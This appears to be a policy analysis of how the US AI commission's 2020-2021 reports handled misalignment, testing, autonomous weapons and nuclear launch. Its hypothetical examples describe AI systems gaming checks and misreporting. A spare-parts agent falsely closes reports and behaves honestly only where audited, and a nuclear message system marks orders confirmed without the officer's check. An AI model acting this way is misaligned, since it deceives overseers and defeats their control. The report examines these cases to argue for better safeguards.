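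*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), a 15-page document by GCRI, FLI and CHAI with 16 recommendations, raised the problem of misalignment in one clause. Its fourth page discusses what could go wrong when agencies add AI to complex systems such as power grids and nuclear command networks. Failures may come from internal malfunctions, from unexpected interactions with the surroundings, "or misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals". This is the textbook statement of the problem, and the word "misalignment" appears nowhere else in the document.

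The next sentence, which begins "In any case," proposes extreme care for all three causes. The authors wanted the first uses of AI in such systems to reduce risk, for example by watching for anomalies and alerting staff. This is sound advice for a malfunction, but a reader unfamiliar with misalignment would not learn from the passage that it needs different safeguards, or that it gets more dangerous as systems become more capable.

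AGI appears in one sentence on page 13, at the end of a recommendation that intelligence agencies give emerging technologies more weight in their forecasts. The sentence calls for particular attention to AGI's possible arrival "in coming years or decades" because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty", but doesn't specify the risk. The footnote cites an *Atlantic* essay by Henry Kissinger, which was perhaps a shrewd choice for defence officials but is not a technical source.

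The rest of the comment covers much more familiar ground. Pandemics and climate change each get a long paragraph, as do autonomous weapons and the "flash war" that could follow if machines escalated a conflict faster than people could react. The comment also quotes Danzig. It cites a 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman to support a general remark that hasty deployment could make AI less safe, but does not mention that the model describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Even the request for more federal money for AI safety research gives as examples the habit of trusting machines too much and the ways an AI system changes the setting in which it operates, but not alignment, which was CHAI's own field.

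The comment doesn't explain why it says so little about loss of control. Its authors wanted to show a consensus among three organisations and built their points on the Commission's earlier papers, so they may have thought that practical requests about testing and diplomacy had a better chance. That would have been a defensible tactic in 2020, but it meant the Commission received the warning without the argument for it. A commissioner could have read all 15 pages carefully and come away thinking that AI safety experts were mainly worried about arms races and poor testing.

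The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which worked on AI ethics more broadly, sent the Commission *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) on 13 January 2021, less than seven weeks before the commissioners approved their final report. The paper drew on a public workshop and responded to the Key Considerations, a set of responsible-AI practices that the Commission had published in 2020. Most of its proposals aimed to get engineers to follow good practice, through shared vocabulary, reviews after failures, dedicated budget lines and rewards for reporting faults.

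The Montreal institute was more concrete about control than the joint comment. It asked for "clear mechanisms for disengaging and deactivating the system when things go wrong", with backup modes that keep working without the "intelligent" parts. It also wanted better handovers between machines and people, citing Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left an ill-prepared crew in charge. Like the Pentagon's principle, these proposals assume that a machine will give up control when told to, or before. The institute's organisational and technical comments do not contain "misalignment", "general intelligence" or "loss of control".

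### Which requests the final report met

The final report of March 2021 answered several of the joint comment's main requests, at least in part.

| Request in the joint comment | Result in the final report |
|---|---|
| AI posts on the National Security Council staff, at least one of them senior | Partly met, with a White House technology council led by the vice president |
| Human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, nuclear ones in particular | Met for nuclear launch |
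| New arrangements with rival powers for calming a crisis quickly | Partly met, with proposed talks on crisis stability with Russia and China |
| Dialogue on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Partly met, with a proposed science and technology dialogue with China |
| A new executive order on autonomous weapons | Not met; the Commission relied on existing Pentagon policy |
| Stringent testing that allows for rare, catastrophic failures | Partly met, with proposals to expand testing |
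| Particular attention to AGI in government forecasts | Partly met, with a short discussion of "more general AI" |

The overlap is weak evidence of influence. Several of the 16 recommendations endorsed ideas that the Commission or the Defense Innovation Board had already proposed, such as ethics training at every level and an expert body to brief the government. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed the White House council, but it came out in October, only weeks after the comment arrived. In the report's opening letter, Schmidt and Robert Work marvelled that a text generator had just written prose like a person's, and wrote that steady progress in AI had become "a step function". The letter does not contain the words "safety" or "accident".

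The joint comment named misalignment as a cause of failure, but the table omits it because the comment didn't ask the Commission to fund research on it, test for it or write it into any rule.

The comment urged the commissioners to publish "non-consensus findings" if they could not agree about autonomous weapons, so that policymakers could see the disagreement. This might have made a minority concern visible, but the commissioners reached consensus on the final report.

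## Testing and "aligning with values" in the 2021 final report

Two months before the three organisations sent their comment, the Commission had described misalignment without using the word. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a guide for national security agencies dated 22 July, lists reward hacking among the ways a machine-learning system can fail. It defines this as a system acting against the intent of its rules because the stated reward and the real reward differ. The spare-parts agent fits the definition well, since its stated reward was a low number of open reports and the real aim was to deliver parts.

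The final report of March 2021 includes an abridged version of the guide as an appendix and draws on the guide in Chapter 7, on testing, and Chapter 8, on civil liberties. The commissioners therefore knew of the problem when they wrote their recommendations to the Pentagon and other agencies, but the recommendations reflect very little of that knowledge.

### Justified confidence

In the official summary of Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI reasoned that if AI systems often fail to work as designed, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. Its remedy was justified confidence, meaning trust based on evidence such as testing. A footnote traces the term, which the White House council had also used in 2016, to an international standard on software assurance. Under that standard, the more heavily people depend on a system,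 the stronger their grounds for confidence must be.

Since no system is perfect, officials have to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence" in a given situation. In a January 2021 draft of the chapter, NSCAI wrote that a commander in combat may sometimes reasonably use a system that might fail but offers an immediate advantage. In other cases, with lives at risk, the commander might want the highest assurance before using a system.

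The Commission described four weaknesses of current AI. Systems make errors, which engineers count as false positives and false negatives. They are brittle at the edges of their competence, and those edges are hard to predict. Enemies can attack them, and they can show unwanted bias. According to a footnote, the science of why, when and how AI systems fail is less developed than it is for other intelligent systems. In this report's terms, these weaknesses are accidents and openings for misuse. Neither the official summary of Chapter 7 nor the January draft contains the words "reward", "objective" or "align".

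The recommendations fall into five areas. The third is test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks whether a system works as specified and suits its purpose.

| Area | Problem | Main remedies | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and reliable AI | Brittleness, attacks and bias | Research on security, robustness and interpretability; risk assessments; better documentation; designs that limit the damage from a failure | Federal research funders and the agencies |
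| Human-AI teaming | People trust machines too much or too little | Long-term research; clear policies on human roles; continuing training | National security research laboratories and the agencies |
| TEVV | Older methods can't give assurance about AI, and agencies lack common metrics | Continuous testing, shared tools and updated test ranges; standards and metrics | The Department of Defense; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
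| Leadership | Only the Pentagon has a dedicated official for responsible AI | A full-time senior lead in each security agency and armed service; a standing body of experts | Agencies and services; the National AI Initiative Office |
| Accountability | Agencies can't see well enough into their own systems | Auditing, reviews of high-risk systems, and ways to raise concerns and appeal | Agencies critical to national security and their overseers |

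Much of this is good advice, and the Commission was right that AI needs "an entirely new type of TEVV". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, agreed. Their study of AI testing, which Air Force leaders had requested, quotes the chapter's statement that confidence requires assurance about how systems will perform.

The wording became milder between January and March. The draft called on the Pentagon to adopt "a sweeping package" of testing methods and resources, while the official summary recommends that it "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities. The draft also called for system designs that limit the "worst-case consequences" of failure, where the summary has only "consequences". This may be ordinary editing, but the joint comment had called for tests that allow for rare, catastrophic failures, and "worst-case" was one of the few phrases in the chapter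 that hinted at such failures.

The advice on monitoring is closer to the problem of control. The Commission wanted systems designed to monitor each component's performance and handle errors when something looks abnormal. Components should also check the data they receive and pass on. In a footnote, the Commission warns that the monitoring itself needs protection, but only from "external espionage or tampering". In the case of the spare-parts agent, the tampering would come from the monitored system itself. Protecting logs from hackers could also keep the agent out, if engineers treated it as a possible intruder.

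Human-AI teaming raises a similar issue. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's notice *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*, the Commission wanted research on "delegated authority, observability, predictability, directability, and trust". Directability, people's ability to redirect a machine, is nearly the opposite of loss of control. The Commission treated it as a problem of design and training. It wanted people and machines to recognise when to pass control to each other, and operators to stay engaged enough to act when necessary, which helps when the machine is ready to hand over control.

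Chapter 8, *Upholding Democratic Values*, deals with a different danger, the harm the government could do to Americans with AI that works. NSCAI's January draft gave the example of analysts combining location records, web browsing and financial transactions to build a detailed picture of one person's life. The proposed remedies were legal and procedural. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) reported that the Commission wanted Congress to require risk and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. EPIC, which had sued the Commission over its secrecy, also listed an independent auditor and a task force on legal restrictions among the proposals, but complained that the Commission proposed no substantive limits on the use of AI.

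One sentence in the draft of Chapter 8 does concern how systems behave. The Commission wrote that AI models can change as their data change and as they interact with other models, "leading to unexpected outcomes", so they need more continuous testing than earlier technology.

### What "aligning" meant

Horvitz chaired the ethics group that produced the Key Considerations, and three other commissioners, Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, served on it. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a longer version with 135 footnotes, came out a month after the final report. The first of its five parts is headed "Aligning Systems and Uses with American Values and the Rule of Law".

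Under "aligning with values", Horvitz and colleagues mostly recommended that officials decide what they value and record the decision. The values are privacy, fairness, inclusion, human rights and the law of armed conflict. In the introduction, they described something close to what alignment means in AI safety, which is making a system pursue its makers' goals. They wrote that this part covers aligning "the run-time behavior of systems" with the "technical encodings of objectives, utilities, and tradeoffs".

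The Commission used "align" just as loosely elsewhere. Its report for the third quarter of 2020 has an annex titled "Alignment of NSCAI Key Considerations" with AI ethics principles, where alignment means that two documents match. In the April text, allies are to "align on how to test" AI, meaning they should agree.

The first practice is to rule out certain outcomes. Policy should forbid some for every system, and developers should then work out which others their own system must never produce. A route planner for supply convoys, for example, might have to obey a general ban on endangering civilians and a specific ban on using bridges that can't carry the trucks. Horvitz and colleagues noted that the Pentagon's system-safety standard already works this way. A planner that obeys such bans can't trade a collapsed bridge for a faster trip. But the bans, like the list of bad outcomes that Andrew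 Moore proposed in 2016, cover only what somebody has thought of.

The next practice concerns thresholds. Suppose the recognition system gives each vehicle a probability of being a missile launcher, and an officer decides how high that probability must be to trigger an alert. With a threshold of 0.5, the system might catch 95 of 100 launchers but also flag 60 of 1,000 trucks. With a threshold of 0.9, it might catch 70 launchers and flag five trucks. Engineering cannot show which threshold is right, because the answer depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher and how bad it is to destroy a truck. Horvitz and colleagues made the same point with a medical system, where one kind of error delays treatment and the other leads to dangerous, unnecessary treatment. They also recognised that spending more on data changes the error rates, so even the size of the budget involves a value judgement.

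The last practice applies to systems that maximise an objective function. If the function combines several goals, somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. Horvitz and colleagues wrote that such weights can be seen as "embedding different values into a system", and gave the example of a self-driving vehicle that has to balance speed against safety.

### Two routes and two sets of weights

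The convoy planner shows how much the weights matter. Suppose it scores two routes from 0 to 1 for speed and for safety. It multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and picks the route with the higher total.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

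With equal weights, route A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 and narrowly wins. If safety has a weight of 0.7, route B scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815 and wins easily. Route A wins only when the weight on speed is above about 0.47. Soldiers' lives may depend on the weight chosen, and without the Commission's advice a programmer might well have set it without telling anyone.

Horvitz and colleagues asked agencies to document the weights, have experts review them, possibly at regular intervals, and be able to change them for different situations. If the planner's code simply multiplies the scores by the recorded weights, the record describes exactly what the system does. After an ambush, an investigator can read the record to learn who decided to give speed so much weight.

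A trained system is different because, although engineers can use the recorded weights to calculate its reward during training, the resulting network has perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, none of which is labelled "safety". Suppose the recorded weights are 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety, but the trained planner behaves as if they were 0.45 and 0.55. In a test with routes A and B, it still picks B, by 0.7475 to 0.735, and passes. Then a new road, route C, opens. It scores 0.9 for speed and 0.75 for safety. By the recorded weights, B is still better, with 0.815 against 0.795, but the trained planner gives C 0.8175 and sends the convoy on that route.

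The test could not have revealed the discrepancy, because the two sets of weights agree on A and B. CNAS (2026) wrote that, more generally, a gap between the intended and learned objectives appears only where the two diverge, which may not happen until the system is in use.

The guide's closest thing to a safeguard is its advice that experts review "run-time execution tradeoffs" as well as documents. A reviewer who compared the planner's choices with the recorded weights would eventually notice something odd about route C. But the first part of the April text, which tells officials how to choose and record weights, does not mention that a trained system might follow different ones. This matters little for the recognition system, because somebody sets its threshold directly. Chapter 7's examples of current AI are perception and classification, and the advice is nearly complete for those systems.

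### Reward hacking and emergent behaviour

In the second part of the guide, on engineering, Horvitz and colleagues divided failures into intentional ones, which attackers cause, and unintentional ones. Unintentional failures include reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those in its training or testing. Horvitz and colleagues added that badly specified objectives can have unexpected and harmful results, as in the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The footnotes cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a 2015 article by Horvitz and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich.

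The Commission did mention misalignment, so it is too strong to say that its agenda left the idea out entirely. The guide names the main way misalignment arises, and the fable is a good choice. In Goethe's version, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember the word that stops it. When he chops the broom in half, both halves go on fetching water. The story is about loss of control as well as a bad instruction, but the guide uses it only to illustrate the bad instruction.

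Their remedies gave the idea little weight. They recommended "red teams", groups who deliberately challenge a system to find its weaknesses, for both intentional and unintentional failures. But they asked for creative and persistent attacks only for the intentional ones. For unintentional failures, they recommended testing against "a thorough list of realistic conditions" that the system is likely to meet. Such testing is the right way to find failures like the snowy truck but a poor way to find reward hacking, because the agent finds shortcuts that the list's writers did not think of. Andrew Critch had made this argument to the White House in 2016.

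Reward hacking follows from the way developers train AI. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explained that they reinforce whatever scores well on a measure, and that most measures only stand in for what people want. For example, passing software tests stands in for code that works.

Grouping reward hacking with distributional shift makes sense from the developer's side, since nobody intends either. Two Washington think tanks later distinguished between them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats ordinary errors as reliability failures and reserves "misalignment" for cases such as a model that exploits a loophole or hides information because that serves its objective. CNAS wrote that a misaligned logistics algorithm is more likely to resist correction than a merely imperfect one.

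The guide might have had more effect if it had included a military example of reward hacking. C4ISRNET's *4 ways AI can let humans down on the battlefield* had already reported one in 2018, from work by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. They imagined a system that defends a network against malware. It might lock people out after learning that they bring in most of the malware, or take a computer offline for good, since a disconnected machine can't catch anything. The article also mentions a program that learned to get a perfect score by deleting the file with the correct answers. By contrast, the examples of current challenges in the guide's engineering part are all about enemies who poison training data, fool sensors or lure a learning agent into a state that helps them.

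The guide's advice on risk assessment has the same emphasis. Horvitz and colleagues told agencies to ask whether others might leak, steal or weaponise a new technology. A footnote cites Matheny's IARPA checklist, as reprinted in a paper by Danzig. The words "loss of control" appear in the April text only in the title of that paper.

The guide's third part, on system performance, uses "emergent" for behaviour that arises when systems interact. For example, one program that tracks vehicles, a second that ranks them as targets and a third that assigns weapons to them could each pass its own tests but do something unexpected when combined. Horvitz and colleagues warned that AI components can become "entangled", so that improving one makes the whole chain worse. They admitted that developers can't fully prepare for some combinations, such as a hasty connection to an ally's system, and that confidence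 then has to come partly from monitoring the systems in use. The April text never uses "emergent" to describe a single trained system that acquires a goal of its own.

The guide also says little about switching systems off. It recommends that dangerous systems fall back to a safe, reduced mode after a failure, and it warns against relying on a human in the loop as a fail-safe, because people get used to approving what a computer suggests. But the April text names only four of the Pentagon's five AI principles, omitting "governable", and contains neither "disengage" nor "deactivate". The word "interruptability" appears once, where Horvitz and colleagues discuss how a system can judge when to interrupt its human operator. The Defense Innovation Board had written in 2019 about whether people can safely interrupt an AI system.

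### How much a clean test record proves

Chapter 7 relies mainly on testing, and statistics gives a partial answer to how much confidence is enough. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−np) for small p. This drops to 5% when np is about 3. So if a system gets through n trials without failing, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

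After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, so a recognition system that examines 10,000 vehicles a month could still make 10 errors a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Testing alone can therefore rarely rule out the rare, catastrophic failures that the joint comment warned about.

Testers can easily overcount independent trials. If they photograph 100 trucks 30 times each on the same afternoon, they have 3,000 pictures but closer to 100 independent trials, so the limit is nearer 3% than 0.1%.

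The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. This assumption fails for the recognition system when it snows, a case the guide deals with sensibly. Horvitz and colleagues warned that test sets may not fully represent real use and that results might not carry over if, for example, the lighting changes. They told agencies to repeat tests for each new setting and to keep monitoring afterwards.

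The assumption can also fail because of how the system responds to the test. Suppose the Air Force tests the spare-parts agent at a depot where auditors count the parts every evening. Closing a report without shipping the part gains the agent nothing there, because the auditors reopen it. The agent learns this and handles all 3,000 test reports honestly. At ordinary bases, where nobody counts, it falsely closes one report in 20. From the tests, the Air Force would estimate a failure rate of no more than 0.1%, but the true rate is 5%, 50 times that limit.

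This can happen even if the agent doesn't know it is in a test. It only has to respond to a difference between the depot and the other bases. Some recent models do notice when people are testing them, which gives them a cue that works almost anywhere. Running more trials at the depot would make matters worse, because after three million clean reports the calculated limit would be one in a million and the true rate would still be 5%.

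Monitoring at the bases would help only if it measured the right thing. A monitor that tracked open shortage reports would show their number falling steadily, and the agent would look better than it had in the tests.

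## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch in the 2021 final report

The Commission relied on testing even for weapons that can kill without further orders. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), Chapter 4 of the final report, the commissioners reached four judgments about such weapons:

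1. The United States can use them lawfully if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorises their use.
2. Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American systems are safe, reliable and lawful in use.
3. There is little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures.
4. A global ban is not in the interest of the United States or of international security.

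They drew one firm line, at the decision to use nuclear weapons, which they wanted every nuclear power to reserve for people.

### Lawful weapons and the case against a ban

The argument that autonomous weapons can be lawful starts with the problem of misidentified targets. An endnote cites a study of Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties. A weapon that recognised targets better than a tired soldier could therefore save civilians.

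Once a commander had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the Commission would let the machine complete the remaining steps, with the commander staying accountable. How often a person should step in would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city would need fresh authorisation more often than one underwater or in space, where conditions change less and there are fewer civilians. The Commission thought that requiring approval for every step could push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons.

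The number of these checkpoints depends partly on uncertainty about how the system will behave. This works well for a recognition system known to struggle in snow, but if a weapon has passed its tests for the wrong reasons, its developers would feel little uncertainty and require few checkpoints.

The Commission based its confidence in the Pentagon mainly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the armed forces receive it. This confidence seems at odds with Chapter 7, where the Commission called for an entirely new type of testing for AI. Four days after the report came out, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,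 a Washington research group, interpreted the Commission as meaning that existing checks would stop an unfit weapon, not that the Pentagon already knew how to build a fit one. Her remarks appear in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Her reading removes the contradiction, but a check that relies on testing can stop only the weapons whose faults the tests reveal.

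The Commission opposed a ban for several reasons. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside each weapon, which states are unlikely to allow. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so the pressure would fall on countries that obey the law. If some allies joined a treaty without the United States, the United States and those allies would find it harder to fight together. The Commission left room for limits on specific types of weapon if verification became possible. It proposed research to make that possible, for example on weapons that keep authenticated records for inspectors to spot-check.

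Criticism began before the final report came out. At a public meeting in January 2021, vice chair Robert Work argued that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", according to Reuters (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, answered that the Commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would only encourage arms races. Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, made a similar complaint in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* and compared the report's warnings about China to the weapons "gap" of the Cold War. In Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?*, the philosopher Sara Van Goozen granted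 that a ban would be hard to monitor, but objected that the Commission had said little about whether governments that can send robots instead of soldiers will go to war more readily.

An article on the legal website Just Security made a more practical criticism, setting out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, and a weapon that learns its targets is even harder to predict. The Red Cross wanted limits on the types of weapon and on where armies use them, and for people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off.

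The Commission was right that verification is a serious obstacle, because an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may differ only in their software. But the United States could adopt most of the Red Cross's limits without a treaty, and the Pentagon had already accepted the idea of an off switch in its "governable" principle. Like the Commission, the critics did not raise misalignment. Neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in the Reuters report or the three articles.

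### How machines could escalate a war

The Commission was more worried about what happens when several countries field these weapons. It listed five strategic risks and paired each with an action. The last column of the table below sorts them by the terms used in this report.

| Strategic risk | Recommended action | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Governments let AI authorise the use of nuclear or other key strategic weapons | Affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use, and seek the same from Russia and China | People hand over a decision |
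| AI systems escalate a conflict by accident | Discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia, and set up a similar dialogue with China | Accident, including interactions between systems |
| Badly designed or badly used weapons behave unpredictably | Develop standards of practice with allies | Accident |
| Autonomous weapons spread without regulation | Fund research on technical ways to prevent this | Misuse |
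| Nobody can verify agreements on AI weapons | Develop ways to verify them | An obstacle to the other remedies |

According to the Commission, escalation can begin when a system fails to perform as intended, when opposing systems interact in complicated ways that nobody has tested, or when a machine or a person misreads a signal. Faster, more automated warfare also leaves less time to de-escalate. Competition makes this worse, since armies that fear being too slow may choose designs that react quickly and leave little room for oversight. Reuters reported that a commissioner from Microsoft, presumably Eric Horvitz, warned about this pressure at the January meeting.

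Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed robot boats. One boat mistakes a rival boat's sharp turn for the start of an attack and fires. The rival boats return fire within two seconds, as their programmers intended. Neither navy has tested its software against the other's, because neither would share it. By the time the two admirals are on the telephone, six boats have sunk and a submarine commander has gone to a higher state of alert.

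Either admiral can still recall her own boats, although doing so alone would leave her side exposed. But both have lost control of the conflict. The Commission used "uncontrollable" in this sense, once in Chapter 4, to describe "conflict escalation". "Loss of control" also occurs once, in a passage on the risk of weapons spreading to unauthorised users. "Misalignment", "reward" and "objective function" do not occur in the chapter or its endnotes. Like Richard Danzig in 2018, the Commission described a danger that does not require machines to have goals of their own.

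Its remedies suit that danger. It suggested an agreement on encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow set rules for their warships, and "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop systems from escalating in certain situations until a person intervened. In the strait, a tripwire might let a boat dodge but not return fire without an officer's approval, which would probably have saved the boats. A tripwire would be less dependable in a system that learns, if crossing or getting around it helped the system reach its goal.

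### The nuclear recommendation

The Commission asked the United States to state clearly and publicly that only human beings, not AI-enabled or autonomous systems, may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the Pentagon to repeat this in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each administration sets out its nuclear policy. Existing policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the United States would give up little by saying so. The Commission expected the statement to make rivals less afraid of a surprise AI-enabled strike and to encourage them to make the same commitment.

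The Commission recommended that Washington then press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers for similar statements. It was unsure that Moscow and Beijing shared its concern. Russia reportedly had a "dead hand" system for launching after an attack on its leaders, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant about such a commitment. If those countries refused, the Commission wanted the United States to lead an international campaign to condemn them.

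Outside experts had asked for much of this. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a meeting on 24 November 2020 at which arms control specialists urged the Commission's representatives to support human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. The specialists wanted people to control "all decisions involving nuclear weapons", not only launch, but the Commission narrowed this to authorisation. An endnote adds that AI should help with early warning, with detecting launches and with combining data from several sensors to weed out false alarms.

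### Why an unverifiable pledge might work

The Commission conceded that nobody could verify these pledges, but thought they could still be stabilising. It described the situation as "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which countries that trust their rivals not to build risky launch systems have less incentive to build their own.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Countries A and B each choose between human and automated launch. Higher numbers are better for A, and B faces the same choices and numbers.

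| A's choice | B's choice | A's result in a prisoner's dilemma | A's result in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human launch | Human launch | 3 | 4 |
| Human launch | Automated launch | 1 | 1 |
| Automated launch | Human launch | 4 | 3 |
| Automated launch | Automated launch | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by automating launch, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps human launch, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. B reasons the same way, so both automate and each gets 2, although each would have had 3 if both had kept human launch. A pledge doesn't change this, because A would automate even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

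In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on B. Automating alone brings A 3 instead of 4, because A takes on the risk of an accidental launch and gains little. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping human launch. Human launch is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A on average, and automation is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Human launch is better when p is above one half. If a pledge by B raises p from 40% to 60%, A's best choice changes from automation to human launch, even without inspection.

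The Commission's argument is therefore sound for an assurance game but not for a prisoner's dilemma, the term it used. The distinction also explains why the Commission could reject a ban on autonomous weapons as unverifiable yet support an unverifiable nuclear pledge. A country that secretly kept autonomous weapons after its rivals had given them up could gain an advantage in battle, but it would gain little by secretly automating its nuclear launch.

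At the CNAS discussion, Michael Horowitz, then director of Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that the United States is confident it could retaliate after a first strike, and asked why such a country would risk automating nuclear launch. Countries whose leaders expect a first strike to kill them might have more to gain. The Commission acknowledged in an endnote that some leaders may trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement was unlikely to change their minds.

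Horowitz compared the pledge to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime. He thought the lack of one had probably made violations more likely, but that the norm against biological weapons was still valuable. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who moderated, called the pledge a "bare minimum" and doubted that countries unable to agree on it could agree on anything harder. Scharre disclosed that he and Horowitz had both been consultants to the Commission. Toner was more critical of the report's tone but also called the pledge "a complete no brainer", though she said it might make sense to revisit it in 10, 20 or 30 years.

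### Handing over a decision and losing one

The pledge would keep governments from giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It would do much less to stop a machine from taking that authority, because the pledge would bind only governments.

Suppose an AI system manages messages in a nuclear command network and has been trained to keep delays short. It learns that the slowest step is an officer's check that each order is genuine, and it finds a way to mark orders as confirmed without that check. Like the spare-parts agent, it is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The government has kept its promise, because it never gave the system any authority over launch, but orders can now go through without an officer confirming them. Preventing this takes engineering, such as physical locks, networks that the system can't reach, and tests of whether it interferes with its own safeguards.

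The Commission came closest to this problem in its last endnote. In the 1970s the United States shared the technology behind permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Commission wondered whether AI could have an equivalent that reduced the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system". "Unauthorized" suggests a system that acts without permission, not just one that breaks. The Commission was unsure whether such a lock could exist without also making the weapon much more effective, which would be a reason not to give it to a rival. The research it recommended was instead meant to stop unauthorised people from firing or reprogramming a weapon.

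The pledge would also be intact if a president ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system, since a human being would still have authorised it. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system reported suspiciously few missiles and partly because ground radar had not picked them up. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) uses the case to show the kind of context that machines often miss.

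However, the pledge gives some protection against loss of control. A government that keeps it has no reason to connect an AI system to its launch controls, and without that connection a misaligned system would be much less able to interfere with them.

### What governments adopted, 2022–2026

The next Nuclear Posture Review, in October 2022, included the statement the Commission had wanted, in broader terms. Britain, France and the United States had already agreed on similar wording that July in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table follows the wording from the Commission to the Trump administration's report of May 2026. It draws on the working paper, the text of the 2025 defence act in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and the Arms Control Association's fact sheet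 *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover information that reaches the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, March 2021 | Authorisation of nuclear use | No |
| Britain, France and the United States, July 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
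| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Not expressly |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Yes |

The word "informing" is the main improvement on the Commission's text, because it extends human control to early warning and advice. Depp and Scharre welcomed the 2022 review but pointed out that it does not specify which actions count as critical, or whether an officer may simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack. The wording of a warning also matters, because an AI that detects fuel going into a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and the second is a conclusion that may be wrong. Depp and Scharre also asked whether the military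 should require two AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, to agree on a warning, as it already requires two independent kinds of sensor. This would help against a faulty system and, if the two did not share the same flaw, against a misaligned one.

Depp and Scharre found two further gaps in a pledge that only humans authorise launch. The first is Russia's dead hand, Perimeter, which reportedly passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer if its sensors detect an attack and headquarters stays silent. Perimeter could arguably satisfy the pledge because a person still makes the last decision. The second is nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Sending one on patrol is not yet a decision to strike, and the military has lost contact with drones before. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators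 lost communications. Depp and Scharre wanted the Pentagon to rule out both dead hands and nuclear-armed drones that can return to base.

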